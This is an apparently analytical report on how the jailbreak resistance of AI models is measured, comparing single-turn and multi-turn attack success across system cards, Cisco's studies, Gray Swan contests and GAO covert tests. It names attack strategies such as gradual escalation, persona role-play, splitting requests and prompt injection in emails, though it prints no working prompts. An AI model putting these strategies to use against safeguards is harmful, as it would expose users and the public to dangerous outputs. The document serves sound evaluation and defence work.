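Safeguards and test settings change between releases, as do the tests themselves. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI reported that its cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The Astra card's jailbreak tests leave out such external safeguards and so measure the model alone, whereas an outside tester attacking the finished product faces both the model and its safeguards. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran all safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, which makes the scores hard to compare with those of models given longer to reason.

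| Date | Release | Break in the series |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Results on harder Production Benchmarks instead of the saturated earlier tests |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | StrongReject without the prompts that every model passed |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Multi-turn jailbreak test instead of StrongReject; simulated users for three sensitive subjects |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Much stronger cybersecurity safeguards around the model |
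| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 update | Safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | New static jailbreak set; warning against comparison with earlier cards |

### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn results under separate headings, so its cards suit this comparison better than OpenAI's. Its single-turn tests mostly measure how Claude models handle plain harmful requests, and the usual score is the share of harmless replies. The summaries of its 2026 cards describe in words how each model compares with earlier ones.

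| Model | Single-turn harmful requests | Multi-turn tests | Break in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Similar to previous models | Comparable overall with Sonnet 4.6 | Revised conversations about tracking and surveillance |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Harmless rate still high | In line with Opus 4.8 | New multi-turn tests on elections |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Undesirable replies somewhat more often than recent models | About as good as Mythos 5 | – |

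These results don't suggest that single-turn resistance improved while multi-turn resistance stayed the same. If anything, the Mythos comparison suggests the opposite, since Anthropic found a slight decline on single-turn requests and hardly any change over several turns. But Sonnet, Opus and Mythos are separate model lines, so the three comparisons in the table don't form a single trend.

Some differences between releases would not appear in an overall rate. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 asked about a user's purpose earlier in the conversation than previous models did, and that Opus 5 gave longer and more detailed answers than Anthropic wanted in some conversations about reducing harm. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, than through the API without that prompt, in both single-turn and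 multi-turn tests. A tester who used the API for one release and claude.ai for the next would record an improvement unrelated to training.

### Little room at the top

Raising the safe-response rate from 98% to 99.5% cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%. That is a fourfold improvement for a service with many users, but it makes later models harder to distinguish on the same test. On a 400-prompt test, failures drop from eight to two, so the next model can improve on at most two prompts. With two failures in 400 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.1% to 1.8%, and its upper end is close to the old 2% rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the failure rate, a tester needs about 200 prompts per model if the starting rate is 20%, and about 9,400 if it is 0.5%.

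Grader errors matter more as real failures become rarer. If a grader catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, true failure rates of 2% and 0.5% are measured as about 3.0% and 1.5%. The fourfold improvement then looks like a twofold one, and a perfect model would score 99%. Such errors have affected OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5, in GPT-5.5's case on translation requests.

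Because failures are rare, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on a large number of conversations. It took anonymised conversations representative of GPT-5.2's traffic, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often the replies broke OpenAI's rules. The estimate fell from 559 to 466 violations per million replies for harassment and rose from 108 to 133 for violence. OpenAI uses these figures mainly to catch large regressions before release. They have little relevance to jailbreaks, because most people in ordinary traffic aren't attacking the model.

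A static test can reach its ceiling within one release. OpenAI tests its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In one test, which placed the attacks in simulated emails, GPT-5.1 Instant resisted 57.5% of them and GPT-5.2 Instant resisted 99.7%. The test examples came from the same data OpenAI used for training, and OpenAI cautioned that the scores don't show how a model would handle new attacks. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped its older prompt-injection tests because they were saturated.

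Attackers may still be able to achieve the goals in a saturated test. In a database of test results, Stanford AIMS classes *JailbreakBench*'s released replies under five jailbreak methods as saturated, but Young's adaptive attacks achieved between 42% and 100% of the same benchmark's goals, depending on the model. Single-message attacks also still often succeed against some current models. Across 15 closed models that Cisco tested in 2026, single-turn success ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%.

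### Safetywashing and general capability

A safety score could also rise because a model is more capable rather than because its safety training is better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *Safetywashing*, using models available in mid-2024. They use the word "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They first computed a capability score for each model from 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning:

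capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)_i.

*B* is a table of standardised results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. PC₁ is the combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, and it captured 70.8% of the variation in results among 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

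| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Inference questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos and rewording | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests with optimised strings of text | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in 1,405 templates from the internet | −31.4% |
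| TAP | Harmful requests reworded by an attacker model | −42.8% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that static adversarial tests may be more open to safetywashing than dynamic attacks. Their clearest evidence comes from image recognition, where the correlation with ordinary accuracy was 97.9% for scores on a fixed set of difficult photographs and −41.8% for scores against an attack computed afresh for each model. All three jailbreak correlations are negative, which does not fit this pattern, because the human templates are a fixed set and the GCG and TAP prompts were transfer attacks, prepared in advance rather than adapted to each target.

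A better way to classify the language tests is by what counts as a good answer. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. It contains nothing to refuse, so more capable models do better. Models score well on a jailbreak test by refusing, and more capable models may also be better at following the attacker's instructions. The evidence that capability helps the attacker is weak, because with 26 models a correlation has to exceed roughly 39% in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, and only the correlation for TAP does.

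The *Safetywashing* results do not support the claim that HarmBench tracks capability more closely than safety. Conley and Chang make that claim about many widely used single-turn benchmarks, including HarmBench, and cite meta-analyses for it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues used HarmBench's harmful behaviours as the goals in all three jailbreak tests. Static jailbreak scores in 2024 were not simply a measure of capability, though such scores can mislead because developers train on similar prompts or because the test is near its ceiling.

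No one appears to have published a repeat of the analysis on models from 2025 or 2026. The correlations could well be different now, because developers have since trained heavily against jailbreaks. Their most capable models may also receive the most safety training, so a positive correlation today might reflect that training rather than capability. To separate the two, researchers would need models that differ in capability but have had similar safety training.

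### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The nearest recent equivalent to Ren and colleagues' test-by-test correlations is a pair of charts in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The company, which tests and ranks AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 and plotted both the index and models' refusal rates against its measure of intelligence. The chart of the overall index can't replace those correlations, because a model's score also rises when it answers harmless requests.

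The index combines four public evaluations with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. One of the public evaluations adapts *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a static set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on threats to national security and public safety, each with its own marking scheme of four to seven questions.

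The Artificial Analysis index mainly tests requests rather than attackers who hold a conversation, and it scores each request as refused or answered. Some of the adversarial prompts may include earlier turns, but the index has no separate multi-turn rate, so it can't be used to compare single-turn and multi-turn results. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attack techniques in later versions.

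The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and have no legitimate use. This makes refusals easier to judge, but developers have probably trained their models hardest to refuse these requests, so the leading models may soon all score near the top.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models itself without safety filters, so only the closed models' scores can include the effect of filters. It can test dozens of models with the same requests and scoring, which is an advantage over the system cards. If it includes several generations from one developer, it could produce the unbroken single-turn series that the cards lack, although the developer might by then have added newer filters to its older closed models.

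## Cisco's 2026 test of 15 closed models with one message and with many

In a May 2026 study, Nicholas Conley and Amy Chang, security researchers at the networking company Cisco, reported single-turn and multi-turn jailbreak success rates for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The study comes closer than the developers' system cards to tracking both rates across releases. It includes several pairs of older and newer models from the same developer, so the results give some indication of whether the two rates move together. But Conley and Chang did not design the study for this purpose, and they leave repeated tests over time to future work.

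### How Cisco ran the two tests

Every model received the same 2,006 single messages, and each message counted as one attempt. Each message combines a forbidden subject with what Cisco calls a procedure, a way of framing or disguising the request. Cisco's public leaderboard, which extends the testing to more models, lists 21 types of content and 55 procedures, one of which is to ask directly.

In the multi-turn test, an attacker could change its approach after reading the model's replies. Conley and Chang count 6,986 such attacks, or about 466 per model, in 1,456 conversations. Network World's *Cisco research finds standard AI safety benchmarks miss the real threat* (2026) describes the five strategies used: escalating gradually (Crescendo), answering a refusal with a new justification, adopting a persona, keeping the purpose vague, and splitting the request into parts that look harmless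 separately.

Conley and Chang used the verdicts in Cisco's existing records without rejudging any replies. They treat the reliability of those verdicts, and the mix of human and automated judging behind them, as outside the study's scope. As with the developers' own scores, judging errors matter most for the lowest rates. If judges wrongly marked 1% of the failed attempts as successes, those errors would account for about 20 of the 44 single-turn successes recorded against Claude Opus 4.5.

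The researchers chose some of the prompts for their high success rate, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary users jailbreak these models. They also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters used in finished products. Some filters may still have been active, because Cisco warned when it launched its leaderboard that some cloud services apply filters that testers can't switch off. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

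Cisco sells guardrails of this kind, so it benefits commercially from high multi-turn attack success rates. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that if no model can withstand a persistent attacker, protection has to come from outside the model, and then names its product AI Defense. This commercial interest makes independent checks more important, though it is not evidence that the figures are wrong. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the five developers did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

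### Rates for all 15 models

The table gives success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points, in order of multi-turn success.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |
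| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.64 | 16.20 | +12.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 to 3.6 | 13.53 | +9.9 to +11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 to 3.6 | 13.36 | +9.7 to +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6* | 12.97 | +10.3* |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 9.6* | 12.61 | +3.0* |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9.6* | 12.18 | +2.6* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
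| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |

For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the table shows the single-turn range that Conley and Chang report for the whole Claude family. The starred figures are estimates based on the leaderboard, which gives each model a combined score *C*, the average of the percentages of single-turn and multi-turn attacks that it resists. If *M* is the multi-turn success rate, the single-turn rate is

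S = 200 − 2C − M.

Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* quotes a combined score of 92.2 for Sonnet 4.5, which gives an estimate of 200 − (2 × 92.2) − 12.97 ≈ 2.6. The estimates are based on the assumption that the leaderboard and the study used the same results. The leaderboard scores it quotes for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 match the study's.

The multi-turn success rate minus the single-turn rate ranges from +55.25 points for Gemini 3 Pro to −34.74 for Nova Lite, with a median of about 10 points. Success rates fall on all three of Amazon's Nova models and hardly rise on GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, although SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) said they climb sharply across every model.

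Single-turn scores can misrank models for a buyer who worries about long conversations. Single-message attacks succeed 2.74% of the time on GPT-5.4 and about 9.6% of the time on its smaller versions, but multi-turn attacks succeed about twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on the smaller versions. The multi-turn difference is too large to be chance. It may not mean that the smaller models refuse more reliably, because a weaker model might also lose track of the conversation or give an answer too poor to count as a successful attack.

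### Why the Nova models have negative gaps

A multi-turn attacker can always start with the message a single-turn attacker would send. With the same material and the same judge, multi-turn attacks should therefore succeed at least as often, apart from chance. On the Nova models they succeed 26 to 35 percentage points less often, so the two tests must differ in more than the number of messages.

The multi-turn prompts cover 96 narrowly defined harms, while the single-turn prompts cover 21 broader types of content and use many disguises that the five conversation strategies don't include. Single messages succeeded most often on hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%). Among subjects with at least 50 attacks in the multi-turn test, murder had the highest success rate, at 61.33%. One single-turn procedure, Imposter AI, succeeded 37.50% of the time across the 15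 models. A model especially vulnerable to such disguises could do badly on single messages and much better in conversations that don't use them.

A filter that checks every message could also produce a negative gap, as Gibbs and colleagues' filter did. Cisco's results don't show that Amazon's service used one, and Conley and Chang don't explain the Nova results.

The same doubt applies to the positive gaps. The difference between prompt sets can lower the multi-turn rate by 35 points on one model, so it can presumably raise the rate on another. The Nova results therefore don't show that conversation makes a model safer, and the Gemini result doesn't show that the extra turns alone raised the success rate by 55 points.

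Effort differs as well, because a single message is one try and a conversation offers several. Five independent tries at each model's single-turn rate would succeed this often, in percent:

| Model | Five tries at the single-turn rate | Measured multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.5 | 11.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.9 | 16.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6 | 23.50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 87.6 | 88.30 |
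| GPT-5.4 | 13.0 | 24.68 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 74.6 | 43.47 |

The close match in the first four rows is probably partly a coincidence, since repeated tries are seldom independent and the prompts differ between the tests. The calculation is far off for the last two models and would put Nova Lite above 99%. Still, for several models, a handful of extra tries could produce the whole gap between single-turn and multi-turn success, so the gap is weak evidence that the conversation itself weakens a model's refusals.

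Cisco recommends that organisations review a model before using it if its single-turn and multi-turn jailbreak success rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models meet this criterion, including Nova 2 Lite, which has the lowest multi-turn rate in the study. The rule would not call for a review of a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests, so buyers would do better to look at the two rates themselves.

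### Crescendo and role-play

Across all 15 models, Crescendo had the lowest success rate of the five strategies, at 20.04%, and role-play the highest, at 29.89%. With roughly 1,400 attacks per strategy, chance can't explain a difference of nearly ten points. The strategies also seem to have been tested on the same models and the same list of harms, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons in the study.

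The choice of model mattered far more. For each strategy, the success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points. All five strategies had high success rates against Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, so its poor result doesn't come from a weakness to just one of them.

Crescendo's last place is surprising for the best-known method of escalation. It ranked first of five attacks on GPT-4o in MT-JailBench, where Zhang and colleagues equalised the budgets and the judging. But MT-JailBench ran a particular program with its own rules for writing messages and handling refusals, whereas Cisco uses the name for incremental escalation in general. Cisco's result depends on how well its attacker escalated, and a better attacker might reverse the order.

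### From one release to the next

Single-turn jailbreak success fell from 4.74% on GPT-5.2 to 2.74% on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released about three months apart, while multi-turn success rose from 23.50% to 24.68%. These changes seem to fit the common claim, but whether they reflect a real difference between the models depends on the number of attempts behind them.

For a success rate *p* measured over *n* independent attempts, the approximate 95% margin of error is

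±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Conley and Chang use this approximation for each model's rates. When a reader compares two models, both have sampling error, and the margin for the difference is

±1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

In the single-turn test, GPT-5.2 failed on 95 of 2,006 prompts and GPT-5.4 failed on 55. That is a fall of 2.0 percentage points with a margin of error of 1.2, so the true fall is probably between 0.8 and 3.2 points. In the multi-turn test, with about 466 attacks per model, the success rate rose by 1.2 points with a margin of error of 5.5, so it might have fallen by 4 points or risen by nearly 7.

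The single-turn improvement is too large to be sampling error, while the multi-turn change could easily be zero. This doesn't show that multi-turn resistance stayed the same. If both true rates had dropped by 2 points, the single-turn test would probably have detected the drop, and the multi-turn test would probably have missed it. With 466 attacks per model, the multi-turn rate has to change by about 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. To detect a 2-point fall from 23.50%, Cisco would need nearly 7,000 attacks on each model, about as many as it ran on all 15 together.

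GPT-5.4 probably didn't improve as much in multi-turn conversations, relative to where it started, as it did on single messages. Single-turn attack success fell by 42% in relative terms. The same proportional fall would have brought the multi-turn rate down to about 13.6%, well outside the margin.

OpenAI's multi-turn test showed a small improvement between the same two models. The two results are compatible because Cisco's margin is wide enough to include a small improvement and OpenAI used different attacks.

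Anthropic's Claude Opus models show a different pattern, with both success rates rising from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Multi-turn success rose from 11.16% to 16.20%, and single-turn success rose from 2.19% to 3.64%. CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026) reports the 3.64% figure. The single-turn rise is 1.4 points, with a margin of 1.0. If both changes are real, Opus 4.6 is slightly less resistant overall than Opus 4.5.

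Two other pairs of models can be compared. The next table gives the changes from the older model to the newer in percentage points, with simple 95% intervals in brackets.

| Older and newer model | Change in single-turn success | Change in multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | −2.0 (−3.2 to −0.8) | +1.2 (−4.3 to +6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 | +1.4 (+0.4 to +2.5) | +5.0 (+0.6 to +9.4) |
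| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 | About 1 point or less | +0.4 (−4.0 to +4.7) |
| Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite | −29.6 (−32.5 to −26.6) | −21.0 (−25.8 to −16.2) |

The change from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite is by far the largest. Multi-turn success fell by 73% in relative terms and single-turn success by 46%, the opposite of what the common claim predicts. Amazon's models were much worse at refusing single-message attacks to begin with, so we may learn little from them about models that already refuse 97% of such attacks. But the change shows that a new release can be much harder to jailbreak in conversation than its predecessor.

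Only the GPT pair shows a drop in single-turn success without a detectable drop in multi-turn success. Four pairs from three developers are too few to establish a general trend.

### Why the real margins are wider

The formula for the margin of error assumes that the attacks are independent. Cisco's multi-turn attacks aren't, because the 6,986 attacks come from 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, with an average of about 4.8 attacks each.

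The leaderboard's categories include 96 harms and five strategies. One attack for each combination would make 480 per model, close to the actual 466. Each conversation in Cisco's count is therefore probably a set of attacks with the same harmful goal, one for each strategy.

Attacks on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together because some goals are much easier to achieve than others. Across the 15 models, 46 of 75 attacks about murder succeeded, but only 2 of 54 about bomb threats did. If a model has failed on an easy goal under one strategy, a second failure on that goal under another strategy gives the tester less information than a failure on a new goal would. In the extreme case where all the attacks in a group have the same outcome, 466 attacks provide no more information than 97.

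Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of attacks in a group and ρ measures how closely their outcomes agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. The margin of error grows by a factor of √D. Conley and Chang warn that their simple margins may understate the uncertainty, but they mention this mainly for small categories and don't correct for grouping.

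The study doesn't give ρ, so any correction has to assume a value. At ρ = 0.3, D is 2.14 and the margins are 46% wider. The intervals for the change in multi-turn success then become:

| Older and newer model | Simple interval | Interval if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | −4.3 to +6.7 | −6.9 to +9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 | +0.6 to +9.4 | −1.4 to +11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 | −4.0 to +4.7 | −6.0 to +6.7 |
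| Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite | −25.8 to −16.2 | −28.0 to −14.0 |

The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, and this holds for any ρ above about 0.08, a very modest degree of agreement. The improvement from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite would still be clearly distinguishable from chance even if ρ were 1.

Both models in a pair apparently faced the same goals, and a goal that is hard on one version is probably hard on the next. Comparing the models goal by goal removes that shared difficulty and can narrow the interval considerably. This requires each attack's outcome on both models, which the published rates don't include. Cisco could probably use those outcomes, without running new attacks, to settle whether Opus 4.6 did worse.

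The single-turn prompts may also form groups, for instance if the same request appears in several disguises. The GPT result probably holds even so, because the fall from 4.74% to 2.74% could plausibly be chance only if grouping reduced the 2,006 prompts to the equivalent of about 700 independent ones.

Small samples also weaken Cisco's advice on updates. Cisco suggests holding back a new release if the jailbreak success rate rises by more than 3 points on any of the three worst procedures or content types. It based that threshold on the widest margin of error for a model's overall single-turn rate. But the 2,006 prompts cover 55 procedures, an average of about 36 each, so two changed verdicts on a typical procedure would exceed the threshold. Cisco would need many more prompts per procedure to keep false alarms rare.

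The leaderboard may eventually show change over time better than any of these pairs. It lists more than 100 models, including seven versions of Claude Opus from Claude 3 to Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. If Cisco ran the same prompts, attacker and judge on all of them, readers could follow both rates over more than two years of releases. But Cisco plans to keep refining its methods, so it would have to rerun the older models after each change.

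### Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning

xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast in a version that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. With reasoning, multi-turn success was 43.47% instead of 88.30%, and single-turn success was 23.98% instead of 34.15%. Even under the most pessimistic assumption about grouped attacks, a multi-turn difference of nearly 45 points is far beyond chance.

Conley and Chang describe the two Grok versions as one model with a setting switched on or off, so their comparison is cleaner than Young's between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. They ran the same tests on both Grok versions and say only that the setting "is associated with" the drop. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model to confirm that nothing else differs between the versions.

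Reasoning reduced the gap between the model's single-turn and multi-turn rates from 54 points to 19, so it helped more in conversations than on single messages. The model still had the third-highest multi-turn rate in the study, and one model is too small a sample to show that reasoning protects models in general.

The result also makes releases harder to compare. OpenAI's models have several reasoning settings too, so a fair comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 has to use the same setting and the same prompts. Conley and Chang ask developers to publish how such settings affect safety, which would help more than another overall score.

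### The 2025 study of open-weight models

Cisco had already compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) found a larger and more uniform gap between the two success rates. The table gives both rates in percent, the gap in percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates.

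| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97 | 92.78 | +70.8 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70 | 87.02 | +70.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70 | 86.18 | +73.5 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07 | 79.65 | +61.6 | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35 | 54.20 | +47.9 | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42 | 48.36 | +40.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.35 | 39.66 | +33.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33 | 25.86 | +10.5 | 1.7 |

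The average jailbreak success rate is 13.11% for single messages and 64.21% for conversations. Based on the rates in the paper, conversations succeed 1.7 to 8.5 times as often as single messages, although Cisco summarises the increase as twofold to tenfold and several news reports repeat that range.

Chang and colleagues sent 1,024 single messages to each model. For the multi-turn test, they set 96 harmful goals and attacked each with the same five strategies. The conversations averaged between five and ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the attacks and scored the replies, which the researchers say ensured an objective assessment. Using one model for both made the judging consistent, but a model can have the same blind spots as attacker and judge, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was old and fairly weak by late 2025. The researchers acknowledge in a disclaimer that the results may include false positives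 and false negatives.

The number of conversations is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 499 across all models, but 96 goals and five strategies would require 480 for each model. It also reports a 94.78% success rate for one strategy on one model, which would require at least 115 attempts if it is a simple proportion. Without a reliable count, readers can't calculate margins of error for the multi-turn rates.

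Chang and colleagues link small gaps to developers' attention to safety, with Gemma 3 1B as their main example. But at 1 billion parameters, it is by far the smallest model in the group, and its gap may be small because it is worse at following a conversation or producing usable harmful text. Young's program later reached all 100 of its goals on the larger Gemma 3 12B. A small gap is also not by itself a sign of safety, since Gemma 3 1B failed on single messages more often than Phi-4, GLM-4.5-Air or GPT-OSS 20B did.

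Cisco repeats the argument in its summary of the 2026 study, saying that wider gaps tend to come from companies that publicly emphasise capability. The study covers only five companies, and the gaps vary widely within one of them, OpenAI. GPT-5.4 has a gap of 22 points, while the estimated gaps for its Mini and Nano versions are about 3 points.

Chang and colleagues also cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, as evidence that adaptive multi-turn attacks succeed where static single-turn attacks fail. But Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, and those attacks can consist of a single message, so their success is evidence that adapting an attack helps rather than that adding turns does.

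Role-play had the highest success rate of the five strategies on the closed models but the lowest average across the eight open models, about 62%. The open-model averages all lie within about four points of one another, so their order means little. At most, the two studies suggest that no strategy is reliably the strongest.

Cisco concludes from the two studies that vulnerability to multi-turn attacks is a structural property of current models. In both studies, such attacks sometimes succeeded on every model tested. But three closed models had lower success rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, so conversation doesn't always make a model easier to jailbreak. The average gap between multi-turn and single-turn rates was about 51 points in November and about 9 in May. This difference isn't a trend, because Cisco tested different models and changed the size of its single-turn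 prompt set in between.

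## Human attackers against the models of 2026

The claim that human attackers still succeed often goes back to a 2024 paper, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, which reported success rates above 70% against hardened small models. Two results from 2026 used different measures. The organisers of a November contest measured the share of attempts that worked, which was below 12 in 100 on any of 24 models and only 3 in 1,000 on the most resistant. Earlier that year, US government auditors counted the products they could misuse if they kept trying, and they succeeded with all four of the most popular AI products. Equally resistant models could produce both the contest's low success rates and the auditors' success with every product.

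### Gray Swan's November 2026 contest

Gray Swan AI, the company behind the CYGNET model in Scale AI's test, has held public red-teaming contests on its Arena platform since September 2024 and has paid contestants over $1 million in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the public contests use models with their guardrails in place. Gray Swan keeps the models anonymous, which should keep contestants from targeting developers with a weak reputation.

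The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* points out that benchmarks such as HarmBench fix the harmful behaviours in advance and use attacks that don't adapt. Live contests avoid both problems. The US standards agency NIST also recommends contests, because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to each target.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, includes the contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of the 24 models, in 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant, in 11.4%. Arena contests collect prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, so these rates may include both.

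Below these results, the tracker lists totals for 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. These totals cover 26 models, but the November ranking has only 24. Gray Swan may have left two models out of the ranking, or the totals may be from another contest. They can't be for the whole Arena, which has tested 147 models in 19 contests.

For these totals, Gray Swan counts every user message as an attempt. If an attacker escalates over ten messages and succeeds with the last, the success rate is 100% per conversation but 10% per message. Scale AI's dataset of human jailbreaks averages more than five messages per conversation, so its rate per message would be 18% even though every conversation in it succeeded. Comparing 2.8% of messages in 2026 with 70% of goals in 2024 would therefore greatly overstate the drop in human success.

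Contestants also differed widely in how often they succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 (26%) broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. Contestants sent about 1,260 messages on average. If every message had the average 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent that many would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. The 74% who never succeeded must have sent far fewer messages, had a much lower chance with each one, or both.

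If the totals come from the November contest, contestants averaged about 105 messages a day for 12 days. Some of them probably used software to write or send their messages, so the contest between people may have been partly automated.

### Chemical and biological safeguards

Gray Swan also tests how well models' safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It has scored 54 models on each subject and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The score is the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt, in percent. The tracker's newest results are:

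| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

Both tests include single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but each score combines the two. If half the attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra were single-turn, its 1.4% score could mean 1.4% in both formats, or 0% for single-turn attacks and 2.8% for multi-turn attacks. The scores therefore can't show whether multi-turn attacks succeed more often. Separate scores for all 54 models would be valuable because they would give one tester's measurements of the gap between the formats on far more models than the 15 in Cisco's 2026 study.

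Gray Swan reuses attacks from its contests in its other tests. If it replays a contestant's conversation on a newer model, the attacker's messages stay the same whatever that model replies. Crescendo conversations worked less well when Russinovich and colleagues replayed them, so the scores might understate how well a skilled person would do attacking these models live.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this field. Kahn reports that the company helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, so it publishes scores for its own customers' models.

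### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for the US Congress, tested AI products as ordinary users encounter them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. GAO chose these four because they were the most popular platforms as of April, according to usage statistics. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios, one involving a threat to national security and the other economic harm. It split the platforms randomly between the scenarios, two to each, and labelled them A to D in the results to conceal their identities.

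All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removal of text or account suspensions, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, a much stricter standard than HarmBench's. GAO said the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

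The companies generally told GAO that they would keep improving their platforms' safety. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold hearings after the new Congress takes over in January (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

Four successes in four tests don't prove that a determined attacker always succeeds. A team with an 80% chance on each platform would succeed on all four about 41% of the time. With a 40% chance on each, it would do so less than 3% of the time, so the true rate for these investigators and scenarios was probably well above 40%. One scenario per platform is too few to rank the platforms.

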